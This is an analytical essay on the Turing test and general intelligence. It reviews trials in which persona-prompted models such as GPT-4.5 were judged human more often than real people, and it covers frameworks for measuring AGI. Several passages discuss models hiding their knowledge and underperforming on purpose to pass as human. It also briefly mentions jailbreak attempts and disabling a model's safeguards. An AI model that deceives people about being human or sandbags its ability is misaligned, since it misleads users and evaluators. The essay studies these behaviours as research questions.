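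GPT-4.5 has since overtaken that forecast, but it used a persona prompt, which supports Kabbach's point that a capable model has to lower its performance to pass. If a judge ignores the freshman-level limit and asks for a warfarin dose, a correct answer gives the machine away. Even permitted questions can expose a model, because answering everything equally well and within seconds looks suspicious when a real student who explains the seasons well may be hopeless at percentages.

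The test can therefore penalise ability, which makes a pass weaker evidence. In the invented figures from earlier, 80% of generally intelligent systems pass and 40% of other systems do. Suppose half of the generally intelligent systems don't hide what they know, and all of those fail. The pass rate for generally intelligent systems as a whole drops to 40%. If the other systems have little to hide and still pass 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of general intelligence.

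A defender can reply that hiding knowledge well takes intelligence, because the machine has to work out what a first-year student would know and which mistakes would look natural. Kabbach considers identifying such mistakes a serious scientific problem. Gonçalves reads Turing as hoping that a machine would pick up human fallibility by learning, without special coaching. A model that judged all this for itself would show real skill in understanding people, but one that had been told to write casually and admit ignorance would need less of that skill. In either case, the judge never sees the knowledge the model is hiding.

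### The observer's part in intelligence

These objections treat intelligence as a fact about the machine that judges may fail to detect. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, thinks Turing saw it differently. The last section of his 1948 report is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and Proudfoot takes "emotional" to mean what philosophers now call response-dependent. On a response-dependent account of colour, for example, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions.

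Under the account, as applied to Turing's test, a computer is intelligent if an average judge finds it intelligent in an unrestricted imitation game. Proudfoot adds that the game must take place in the actual world. This rules out imaginary machines that nobody could build, such as one that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Like Turing, she offers only a sufficient condition for intelligence.

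Her main evidence is what Turing wrote about intelligence, above all his description of it as an emotional concept. She also uses the design of the game to argue against the common view that he was testing the machine's behaviour. Turing scored the game by how often the judge decided wrongly. A test of behaviour alone could have been a series of tasks for the machine, with no deception and no human rival.

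If Proudfoot is right that convincing the right judge in the right conditions is enough for intelligence, the objection that a machine has *only* convinced a judge is no longer strong. Intelligence is still not a matter of taste or popular opinion. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll. *Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'* also points out that he made the judgment of intelligence depend partly on the properties of the thing observed, which suggests that he considered intelligence real.

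In earlier work Gonçalves objected that such a standard would encourage engineers to build machines merely to deceive, and would pass "mechanical parrots". Proudfoot answers that there is no reason to expect a parrot to do best when the judge can ask anything. That is plausible, but it depends on unrestricted questioning. A freshman-level test restricts the questions, so passing it does not meet Proudfoot's criterion, just as a white wall looking red under a red lamp does not lead us to conclude that it is red.

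Her account is also about thinking, which is different from competence across most cognitive tasks. A system's ability to learn to keep a company's books, for example, does not depend on how anyone responds to it in conversation.

Rapaport goes further than Proudfoot, arguing that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. He compares the test to a television cooking competition, where a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that another judge would love. He concludes that intelligence is in the eye of the judge, whereas Proudfoot explicitly denies that it is in the eye of the beholder.

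Rapaport's concern is practical, since people already act on what models tell them. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged the actor with a professor of the same name. Rapaport urges judges to err on the side of disbelief, and lists abilities he thinks language models lack, such as making plans and carrying them out. He admits that the list may soon be out of date, and the example of planning already is, because models now work through long software tasks as agents.

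Rapaport is right that people will respond to convincing machines whether or not philosophers agree about intelligence. But the search result misled because it was wrong about Grier, and it would have been just as wrong if everyone had believed the system was intelligent. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model still has to find out what it can do. Rapaport's claim is about how we should treat these systems, and it leaves open whether a pass establishes general intelligence.

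### If the machine did not have to pretend

*Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) proposes that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them. Hayes and Ford had made a similar case by comparing AI with flight. They thought making a useful machine pass for human was like gluing a beak onto an aeroplane. Early inventors copied feathers and flapping wings because birds were the only example they had, and progress came when engineers worked on lift and stability as separate problems.

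If the judge in a freshman-level test knew the witness was a machine and assessed the quality of its answers, the machine would have no reason to hide its knowledge, and ability would no longer count against it. Most of French's objection would also disappear. A model could rate pens as weapons much lower than people do and give a sensible reason without being marked down. The judge could also test the abilities French considers central to general intelligence, such as drawing analogies and learning new concepts, without the risk that the answers would reveal a machine.

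If the judge marked answers, a system would not need to pretend to be human, and the judge could record partial success. This would address Hayes and Ford's objection about a con artist but not their concern about the judge, because weak questions can make a system look better than it is, whether or not it is pretending.

The ELIZA effect might get worse. Many of ELIZA's users knew they were typing to a program and still responded as if it were listening. Without a human witness, nothing would also offset a judge's readiness to see a mind. The judge would need questions with checkable answers, but many good freshman-level questions, such as when to break a promise, have none.

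Gunderson's complaint about the vacuum cleaner would still apply to an honest conversation, because a machine that talks well about many subjects has yet to show that it can do the other things general intelligence requires.

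## What recent controlled trials found

Most of these arguments predate any machine that could compete with a human witness. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported the trial in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people. The full account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a replication with longer conversations. (Benjamin Bergen co-wrote these papers; Leon Bergen co-wrote the *Nature* comment.) Machines failed badly in other researchers' trials, but those trials used different models, prompts and kinds of conversation, which greatly affect the results.

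### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who took part for course credit and were 21 years old on average. They also paid 158 people, aged 39 on average, through Prolific, a website where researchers find participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness.

The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and one to a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. Nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters at once. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that instant answers would not give it away. At the end, the judge decided which one was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight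 messages, so a typical judge sent only about four messages in each window.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. In a plain prompt, Jones and Bergen told the language models they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. They also supplied background that the human participants would share, such as recent news and the psychology department's current courses. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o received only the plain prompt.

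The win rates were as follows, with 50% expected by chance:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the human witnesses as the human significantly more often than chance. This partly answers Hayes and Ford's complaint that success in the imitation game means finding no difference. The judges did respond to a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but it led them to mistake the machine for the human.

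LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates is less certain. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, and LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates. With so few games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so the undergraduates may have had some ability to recognise it that the trial was too small to detect.

The trial included ELIZA to check that the judges were not simply guessing. In both groups, the judges identified the human significantly more often than chance when the machine was ELIZA. This result is useful for estimating the likelihood ratio, because ELIZA is the one machine in the trial that everybody agrees lacks general intelligence. But a keyword program from the 1960s is far from a generally intelligent system, and we can't infer from ELIZA's failure how often the systems in between would pass.

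GPT-4o's result makes it hard to treat the win rate as a measure of ability. GPT-4o can explain why Australia has summer in December and work out a price after a 20% rise and a 20% cut. ELIZA can do neither, yet judges mistook the two for human about equally often. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The undergraduates were harder to fool than the online workers, whichever machine they faced. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, the students usually picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human over a fellow student.

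A win rate of 73% is odd because a perfect imitator would win only half its games. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. ELIZA benefited from these expectations too, as when one judge judged it human because "I don't think AI would be so rude". If people came to expect rudeness from AI, ELIZA's win rate could fall without any change to the program.

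### What the judges asked

Dennett's argument requires judges who use their freedom to ask anything. In these games, most didn't. Jones and Bergen classified the judges' strategies, allowing more than one per game:

- Small talk about daily life or personal details, in 61% of games.
- Questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, in 50%.
- Asking directly whether the witness was human, in 19%.
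- Questions about the witness's immediate situation, such as the weather or the chat window, in 13%.
- Questions testing knowledge or reasoning, including current events, in 12%.

Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could give only a gut feeling.

Most of the conversations were narrower and less demanding than the freshman-level standard. The rules allowed a wider range of subjects, but a judge with about four messages per witness could not cover many, and few tried. GPT-4.5's 73% is therefore good evidence that it can hold a convincing short conversation about everyday life, but much weaker evidence that it could answer introductory questions across many subjects. Other tests may show that it can.

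The judges may have had good reason to choose the questions they did. They were trying to find the human, and a correct answer to a history question is no longer strong evidence that a witness is human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see social intelligence as the human ability that is hardest for machines to imitate. A judge who wants to expose a machine may therefore avoid the questions that would reveal most about its general competence. In 1950, when no computer could discuss a sonnet, the same question could both expose a machine and test its general competence.

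Judges were most often right when they said something strange, such as typing nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message intended to make a model abandon its instructions. Both tactics were rare, so it isn't clear whether they worked or whether more skilful judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models have learned from many descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. This supports the explanation that Kapor underestimated how much people have written about bodily and emotional life.

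Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. One judge explained, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." This is direct evidence that a machine's knowledge can make judges less likely to think it is human.

### The fifteen-minute games

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 online workers and a fifteen-minute limit. Judges could not stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used the newer GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

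GPT-5 won 59.3% of its 150 games, LLaMa won 55.6% of 151, and ELIZA won 16.8% of 95. GPT-5's result was marginally above chance, and LLaMa's was not significantly different from chance. Judges again could not reliably identify the human when the machine was a language model with a persona, but they did so easily against ELIZA.

Because the model and the time limit changed together, these figures do not show that GPT-5 is a worse imitator than GPT-4.5. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because online workers judged them in both versions of the test. With more time, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but both are consistent with extra time helping the judge. LLaMa still passed, although fifteen minutes may also be too short to expose some weaknesses.

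### Why the persona prompt mattered so much

A language model writes each message from its prompt and the conversation so far. Developers train chat models to be helpful assistants, so the models tend to write polite, complete and well-informed answers unless the prompt directs otherwise. The plain prompt gave the models a goal but no advice on how to reach it. The persona prompt described a young introvert who uses slang, which helps avoid many of the usual giveaways. An introvert can plausibly give short answers, slang makes the writing less polished, and gaps in knowledge are unsurprising in a young person.

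To choose this prompt, Jones and Bergen ran an exploratory study of five prompts with seven language models and picked the combinations that worked best. They then tested those combinations in new games, so the 73% is not just a lucky score from the exploratory study. But it measures how well a model can do after people have found out what convinces judges.

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18, while replacing one model with the other under the plain prompt changed the win rate by only 2 points. The persona prompt described an introverted young person. It could not have taught GPT-4.5 arithmetic, history or how to learn a new job, so a gain this large implies that the win rate does not measure general intelligence.

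One could reconcile a failure with the plain prompt and a pass with the persona prompt by treating the failure as a missed detection and the pass as the evidence that counts. But this requires a reason to think that systems without general intelligence rarely pass even with good prompts, and the comparison with ELIZA does not provide one.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine GPT-4.5's pass. All AI systems, including ELIZA, need some programming or instruction, and a language model without a prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the model, which would make the persona prompt unnecessary. These are good reasons to accept that GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game, but they are less helpful in deciding how much of the skill was its own, because the researchers had worked out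 how it should behave.

An intelligent person told only to pass as a first-year student would probably think to be brief and casual, and to avoid showing too much knowledge. The models given the plain prompt could have done the same, but did not do it well enough. Jones and Bergen conclude that even very capable models cannot easily infer which behaviour will seem human. Alternatively, the models might have been able to describe a suitable character if asked, but their training as assistants kept them from playing it unprompted. Asking models to write their own persona prompts would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

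People suspected before these trials that such prompts worked by lowering the judge's expectations. In a two-party test reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. GPT-4 played a terse young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and did not take the game seriously. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) compares this character to Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old. It also reports that judges in the GPT-4 trial called the real people human 67% of the time, more often than they did GPT-4.

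Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot explain a pass in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the actual person, not just plausible, in at least half of its games. They are right that tricks alone are not enough. ELIZA's replies were often evasive or irrelevant, and it lost most of its games. GPT-4.5 had to understand what judges wrote and answer sensibly before slang could help it.

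When both witnesses answer sensibly, style may decide the verdict, and only GPT-4.5 had received expert advice on style. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. A trial with coached human witnesses would show how much of the machine's advantage came from the character.

In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". This makes the result more important for anyone worried about deception online. It doesn't similarly strengthen the result as evidence of general intelligence, because a short description of a character is enough to make a failing model pass the test.

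### A closer copy of Turing's game

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand followed Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as they could. They ran 37 games between a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and 37 between a man and a woman to provide the baseline that Copeland considers essential.

The judge practised on a dummy chatbot that gave a few fixed replies, then sat in a separate room with one laptop for each witness. There was no time limit. The judge finished by sticking a note reading "computer" on one laptop and "human" on the other. For the games with a machine, the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, in line with Turing's wish for non-expert judges.

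The judges identified the computer in 36 of the 37 games (97%). In the games between a man and a woman, they identified the man in 16 of 37 (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed by Turing's scoring rule, and the gap is too large to be explained by the small number of games. The 43% also gives some support to Jones and Bergen's simpler design. If judges are close to chance when a man imitates a woman, experimenters can save time by comparing the machine's result with 50% instead of running those games.

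Games against the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, and those between a man and a woman lasted about 24. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues think they reached a different conclusion from earlier trials because they removed the time limit. Their own analysis only weakly supports this, since judges were not correct more often in longer games. That could be because judges stopped early when they were sure, so the longest games involved the hardest decisions.

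The choice of model and prompt may matter more. GPT-4-Turbo was told to play a student at the same university and to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes. Formal language is nearly the opposite of the slang that worked for GPT-4.5. The model was also told to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself.

Jones and Bergen's results for GPT-4o, which is from the same family, were similar. Without a persona, it lost almost four out of five games, even with a five-minute limit. Although their conclusions differ, both trials found that judges can usually recognise a GPT-4-generation model when it lacks an effective persona.

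Temtsin and colleagues concluded from their trial that claims of machines passing were unsupported, and noted that rapid progress would make regular retesting necessary. Their evidence still counts against claims about GPT-4-Turbo, but it cannot overturn a result for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which they did not test. Repeating their procedure with a newer model and the slang persona would be useful because it includes the man-and-woman baseline that Turing proposed and most modern trials leave out.

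### Machines that speak

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested spoken conversation, which lets judges hear a voice, unlike typed conversation. They tested nine systems that listen and answer aloud, including versions of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers recorded conversations with the systems in a studio, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, on everyday topics. Another 397 people then played an online game in which they listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine.

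None of the nine systems passed. Listeners called them human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese. The systems failed even though the researchers had discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it wasn't human.

To find out why, Li and colleagues had people rate the dialogues on 18 features, from logical coherence to the sound of breathing. The systems were nearly as good as people at remembering what had been said and keeping a conversation coherent. They did badly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and seldom said "um" or hesitated. They were also too agreeable. When a speaker mentioned a five-day trip around Korea, one system replied, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

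The researchers also used speech synthesis to read scripts aloud, some lightly edited from real conversations between people. Listeners called these recordings human less often than recordings of people, but more often than they did for most of the nine systems. Words that came from people could therefore sound like a machine's when spoken in a synthetic voice.

This is close to French's objection that the imitation game detects human quirks. A system that never breathes or hesitates fails for reasons that have little to do with its ability to think, a problem Turing's teleprinter avoided. The failures therefore give us little reason to doubt the systems' general intelligence. Their near-human coherence is also weak evidence for it, since a minute of talk about holidays or shower habits demands very little. The listeners heard finished recordings, so they could not ask questions to test the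 systems further.

### Reading a conversation instead of questioning

The largest of these studies mostly has the same limit. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The answers came from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, which included conversation, word association, captioning photographs and naming the main colour in an image. In most tests, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

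An earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the conversation task in detail. Judges called the human side of a conversation human 66% of the time and the machine side human 53% of the time, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. When BlenderBot, an older chatbot, talked to another AI, judges called the conversation human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people.

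The result changed when judges could ask the questions. In a live three-party version, they identified OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, though there were only ten conversations, according to Antipov (2026) in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга*, a Russian news report on the study. Judges asked about family, age and feelings, and the model sometimes exposed itself by refusing a question because it was an AI. Its typing speed and the length of its answers gave further clues. The judges were right even when the human witnesses tried to imitate a machine.

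Zhang and colleagues then repeated the live test with another model, LLaMA-3-70B, after disabling the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests. In 188 new trials with 28 people, judges made some mistakes, but they became more accurate as the conversations grew longer. Part of GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure may therefore have come from its safety training, which has no obvious connection with its intelligence. The change of model could also explain the different results.

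The contrast between the live and the finished conversations supports Dennett's insistence on a judge who can ask questions. Someone reading another person's conversation can't follow up on a suspicious answer or change the subject. The 72,191 tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about how human an AI's output seems to a bystander, but very little about whether it would still seem human under questioning.

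The study also bears on Hayes and Ford's warning that a judge may simply have failed to notice a difference. Zhang and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers to sort human answers from machine answers. In the conversation task, a classifier that saw only single sentences correctly labelled 65% of the human ones and 67% of the machine ones, a better detection rate for machines than that of people who read whole conversations. The classifier most easily detected BlenderBot, the model people found hardest to detect. The classifiers had seen far more labelled examples than the people had, and with equal training the two performed about equally well in this task. Still, BlenderBot's output had a detectable pattern that the human judges had mostly missed. Such a pattern may have nothing to do with intelligence, but it means that a machine can fool a judge and still be distinguishable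 from a person.

Chatbots do not necessarily make good judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven chatbots spotted only three AI participants in 98 tests. A judge that calls nearly everyone human will miss most machines, however poor they are, so the low score alone does not show that the AI participants imitated people well. Li and colleagues found this bias when they asked AI models to judge their recordings. An audio version of GPT-4o recognised 96% of the conversations between people but only 27% of those with a machine.

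Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to measure intelligence, and one of their findings is a good reason not to use their scores that way. In the captioning task, how often a model fooled judges was barely related to how well it did on standard measures of caption quality. The model GIT did better than the model BLIP on those measures, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for a person's.

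A machine can mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf and seem human because people make the same mistake. It can also describe a photograph correctly but seem like a machine because it misses what a person would find striking. Captions are much simpler than conversations, so the weak relationship between being accurate and seeming human may not fully carry over. But the same separation appeared when a persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points, making it seem much more human without changing what it was able to do.

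## How much a test without an expert subject leaves out

Even a judge who marks answers only on quality, not style, can ask a limited number of questions. The judge can use them for breadth, asking one question on each of many subjects, or for depth, asking harder and harder questions about one subject. The freshman-level standard requires many subjects but doesn't say how many, and it limits depth.

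The question about Australia's summer shows where that limit falls. A student can explain that the southern half of the Earth tilts towards the sun in December. A judge could then point out that the Earth is closest to the sun in early January, and ask why southern summers aren't hotter than northern ones. (The southern hemisphere has more ocean, which warms slowly.) The judge could go on to ask how the climate will change over the next ten thousand years as the date of closest approach moves through the calendar. Most freshmen could explain the tilt, a few could work out the effect of the ocean, and hardly any could attempt the climate question.

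### The odds of missing a weakness

Suppose a system answers badly on 5% of subjects and well on the rest. If the judge picks subjects at random, each question has a 95% chance of missing the weak ones, so the chance that *n* questions all miss them is 0.95ⁿ. The table gives the chance of missing every weak subject for this system and for two others:

| Questions asked | Weak on 1% of subjects | Weak on 5% | Weak on 20% |
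|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 41% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | under 0.01% |

In the five-minute trials, a typical judge sent each witness about four messages. Even if every message had raised a new subject, a system weak on one subject in 20 would have escaped notice about four times in five.

The importance of a 5% weakness depends on which abilities it covers. Plenty of intelligent people know nothing about opera or chemistry, but a system that is weak at learning new procedures or noticing its own mistakes will have trouble with many other tasks.

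The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that one question is enough to expose a weak subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, and says that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn success into failure. If so, a system that answers one question about percentages correctly may still get others wrong.

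We seldom need 60 questions to judge a person, because we expect human abilities to go together. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this expectation is badly wrong for AI systems, which lack some of the processes behind human performance, including metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. Dennett's quick probe depends on a close link between the abilities a judge tests and those the judge doesn't, so a few good answers are weaker evidence of the untested abilities when that link is looser.

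### Choosing questions well or badly

A skilled judge can do much better than these odds by choosing questions deliberately. If each question has a 50% chance of falling within the weak 5%, four questions will all miss it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), which is nearly as good as 60 random questions.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, shows how much more a tester can find by targeting models' weaknesses. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers rejected any that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's stronger o1 scored 8%, although chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests.

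A judge in a conversation test could not borrow questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because they require graduate-level expertise and most human witnesses would fail them too. The judge needs questions that ordinary people find easy and models find hard, and has to keep replacing them as models improve. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was scoring 57.2% on the exam with tools, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

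Small talk is worse than random questioning at finding weak subjects, because it keeps returning to a few topics that people have written about extensively. If only one small-talk question in 200 touches a weak subject, a judge who asks 60 such questions would miss every weakness about 74% of the time. Most judges in the recent trials relied on small talk and personal questions.

*General intelligence test*, a forum post, proposes letting the judge pick any real-world problem without announcing it beforehand. It describes the purpose of the Turing test as catching a machine doing something stupid, and suggests that the range of human conversation may be too small for that, given how many examples the internet contains. A pass reveals more when the test has fewer restrictions, and a freshman-level limit is a restriction that lets the machine's developers know in advance that no expert question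 will come up.

Some readers replied that people also do badly in unfamiliar situations, even ordinary ones such as looking for a typo in a web page's code. The author had already accepted that human intelligence is general only to a degree. A judge can allow for this by giving the same problem to human witnesses and counting a machine's failure only if most of them solve it.

### Feigenbaum's expert test

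Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed testing depth instead of breadth. He had helped to create expert systems, programs that solve difficult problems in one field with knowledge supplied by specialists. Some of them performed as well as the best people in the world, but none would have passed Turing's test, because they could do almost nothing outside their field. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, suggested a version in which the machine has to match a specialist:

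1. The organisers choose three fields in science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology.
2. In each field, the machine plays alongside a member of the US National Academies, which elect leading researchers.
3. Another Academy member from the same field questions both without knowing which is which. This judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague.
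4. The judge says which witness is the colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with other pairs of Academy members.
5. The machine succeeds if the judge in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably tell the difference.

The organisers may also limit the conversation to technical jargon, so that a machine doesn't lose because of its poor everyday language.

Feigenbaum expected a test of expertise to be more manageable than Turing's test, because ordinary conversation required a huge store of common knowledge, and computer scientists were much better at programming reasoning than at building such a store. Language models have since acquired common knowledge by training on text. Feigenbaum had hoped for something similar, proposing that programmers encode a beginner's understanding of a field from an introductory textbook and that the machine then read more advanced material to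 reach the level of a college major, a master's degree and a doctorate. A freshman-level test examines roughly the level at which he expected the machine's education to begin.

Feigenbaum's test has a serious gap as evidence of *general* intelligence, though, because a machine needs to succeed in only one field and may do so entirely in jargon. A program that knew molecular biology and nothing else could pass. A machine can also fail for being too able, as in Turing's test. Feigenbaum observed that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to pick out because it would offer theories that no human had reached.

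### Whether to require expertise

One reason to require expertise is that specialist questions are harder to answer by repeating familiar material. Thousands of web pages explain the seasons, but few deal with an unusual patient or an experiment that went wrong last week. An expert judge can also notice errors that a non-expert would miss.

Expert knowledge also matters in practice. Feigenbaum wrote that if he fell seriously ill at Stanford, he would want colleagues to rush him to the medical school rather than the mathematics department, because the mathematicians' powerful reasoning would be almost useless without medical knowledge. A freshman's knowledge of biology would not help much either. If we expect a generally intelligent system to be useful in such situations, we have to test whether it knows anything in depth.

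Nobody would say that mathematicians lack general intelligence because they can't treat a heart attack. Most people could not pass as a leading specialist in any academic field, so a test that requires this sets a standard above ordinary human intelligence. A commenter on *General intelligence test* makes the same point, arguing that the standard should be based on the average person rather than on educated and gifted people.

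*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a similar baseline. It would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, a minimum that a first-year university student has just reached. The sample would also include engineers and doctors, but no one would have to be an expert to be included.

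This reply is right about what general intelligence requires, but expertise could still be evidence of the ability to learn. A doctor once knew no medicine, so the doctor's knowledge shows that a person can master a difficult subject. A language model's medical knowledge shows that its training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the finished system can learn a subject that was not in its training. A judge can test that more directly without expert questions, for example by inventing a card game, explaining the rules and asking the witness to play.

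### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The idea of an "emerging" AGI, the level at which DeepMind researchers placed the chatbots of 2023, comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They rate breadth and depth separately. A system is either narrow or general, depending on the range of tasks it can do, and its performance falls into one of five levels:

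- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
- **Virtuoso:** at least the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than every human.

Above the emerging level, a system is compared only with people who have the skill being tested, so its English writing is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman but narrow. A general system's rating depends on the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise it. In 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple programming, but that wasn't enough to raise its overall rating.

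A freshman-level pass fits near the bottom of this scale. Matching a freshman across many subjects would be evidence of the emerging level, and perhaps of competence at common skills such as reading. Morris and colleagues think many existing definitions of AGI correspond best to "Competent AGI", which is much harder to reach. A competent system would have to translate as well as a typical translator and keep accounts as well as a typical bookkeeper. If the list of tasks includes many professions, no single person would meet that standard either.

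Morris and colleagues call the Turing test insufficient for measuring AGI, partly because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. But their approach also relies on a sample of tasks. If a system can't do something that people typically can, it is not an AGI at that level. If it passes most of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that testers keep adding, they are willing to assume that any remaining failures are too unusual to matter. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too.

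The benchmark Morris and colleagues describe follows reasoning close to Dennett's, but with a larger and more demanding sample of tasks. It would include tests of whether a system can learn new skills and knows when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues did not build the benchmark, so their scheme specifies what to measure but not which tasks to use or how many a system must pass.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the choice between narrow and general for treating generality as all or nothing. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes grading generality by how many kinds of task a system has mastered, with one level for the majority of human cognitive domains. Grading would suit a conversation test better, because a judge who had covered only a dozen subjects could credit the machine with those without calling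 it general.

### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) sets out a more detailed scheme. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results.

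The scheme divides intelligence into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. Each area has smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, covers deduction (2%), finding a rule from examples (4%), understanding what other people know (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to feedback (1%). Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but no fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available and may reach somewhat different scores.

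The last column below is a rough count of how much of each area a judge could examine in a single text chat.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Within reach of a text chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
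| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **55%** |

Working memory holds information for immediate use, and most of its marks are for sounds, images and video. Long-term memory storage means learning something, such as the name of a person met yesterday, and keeping it. Retrieval means recalling stored knowledge quickly and without making things up.

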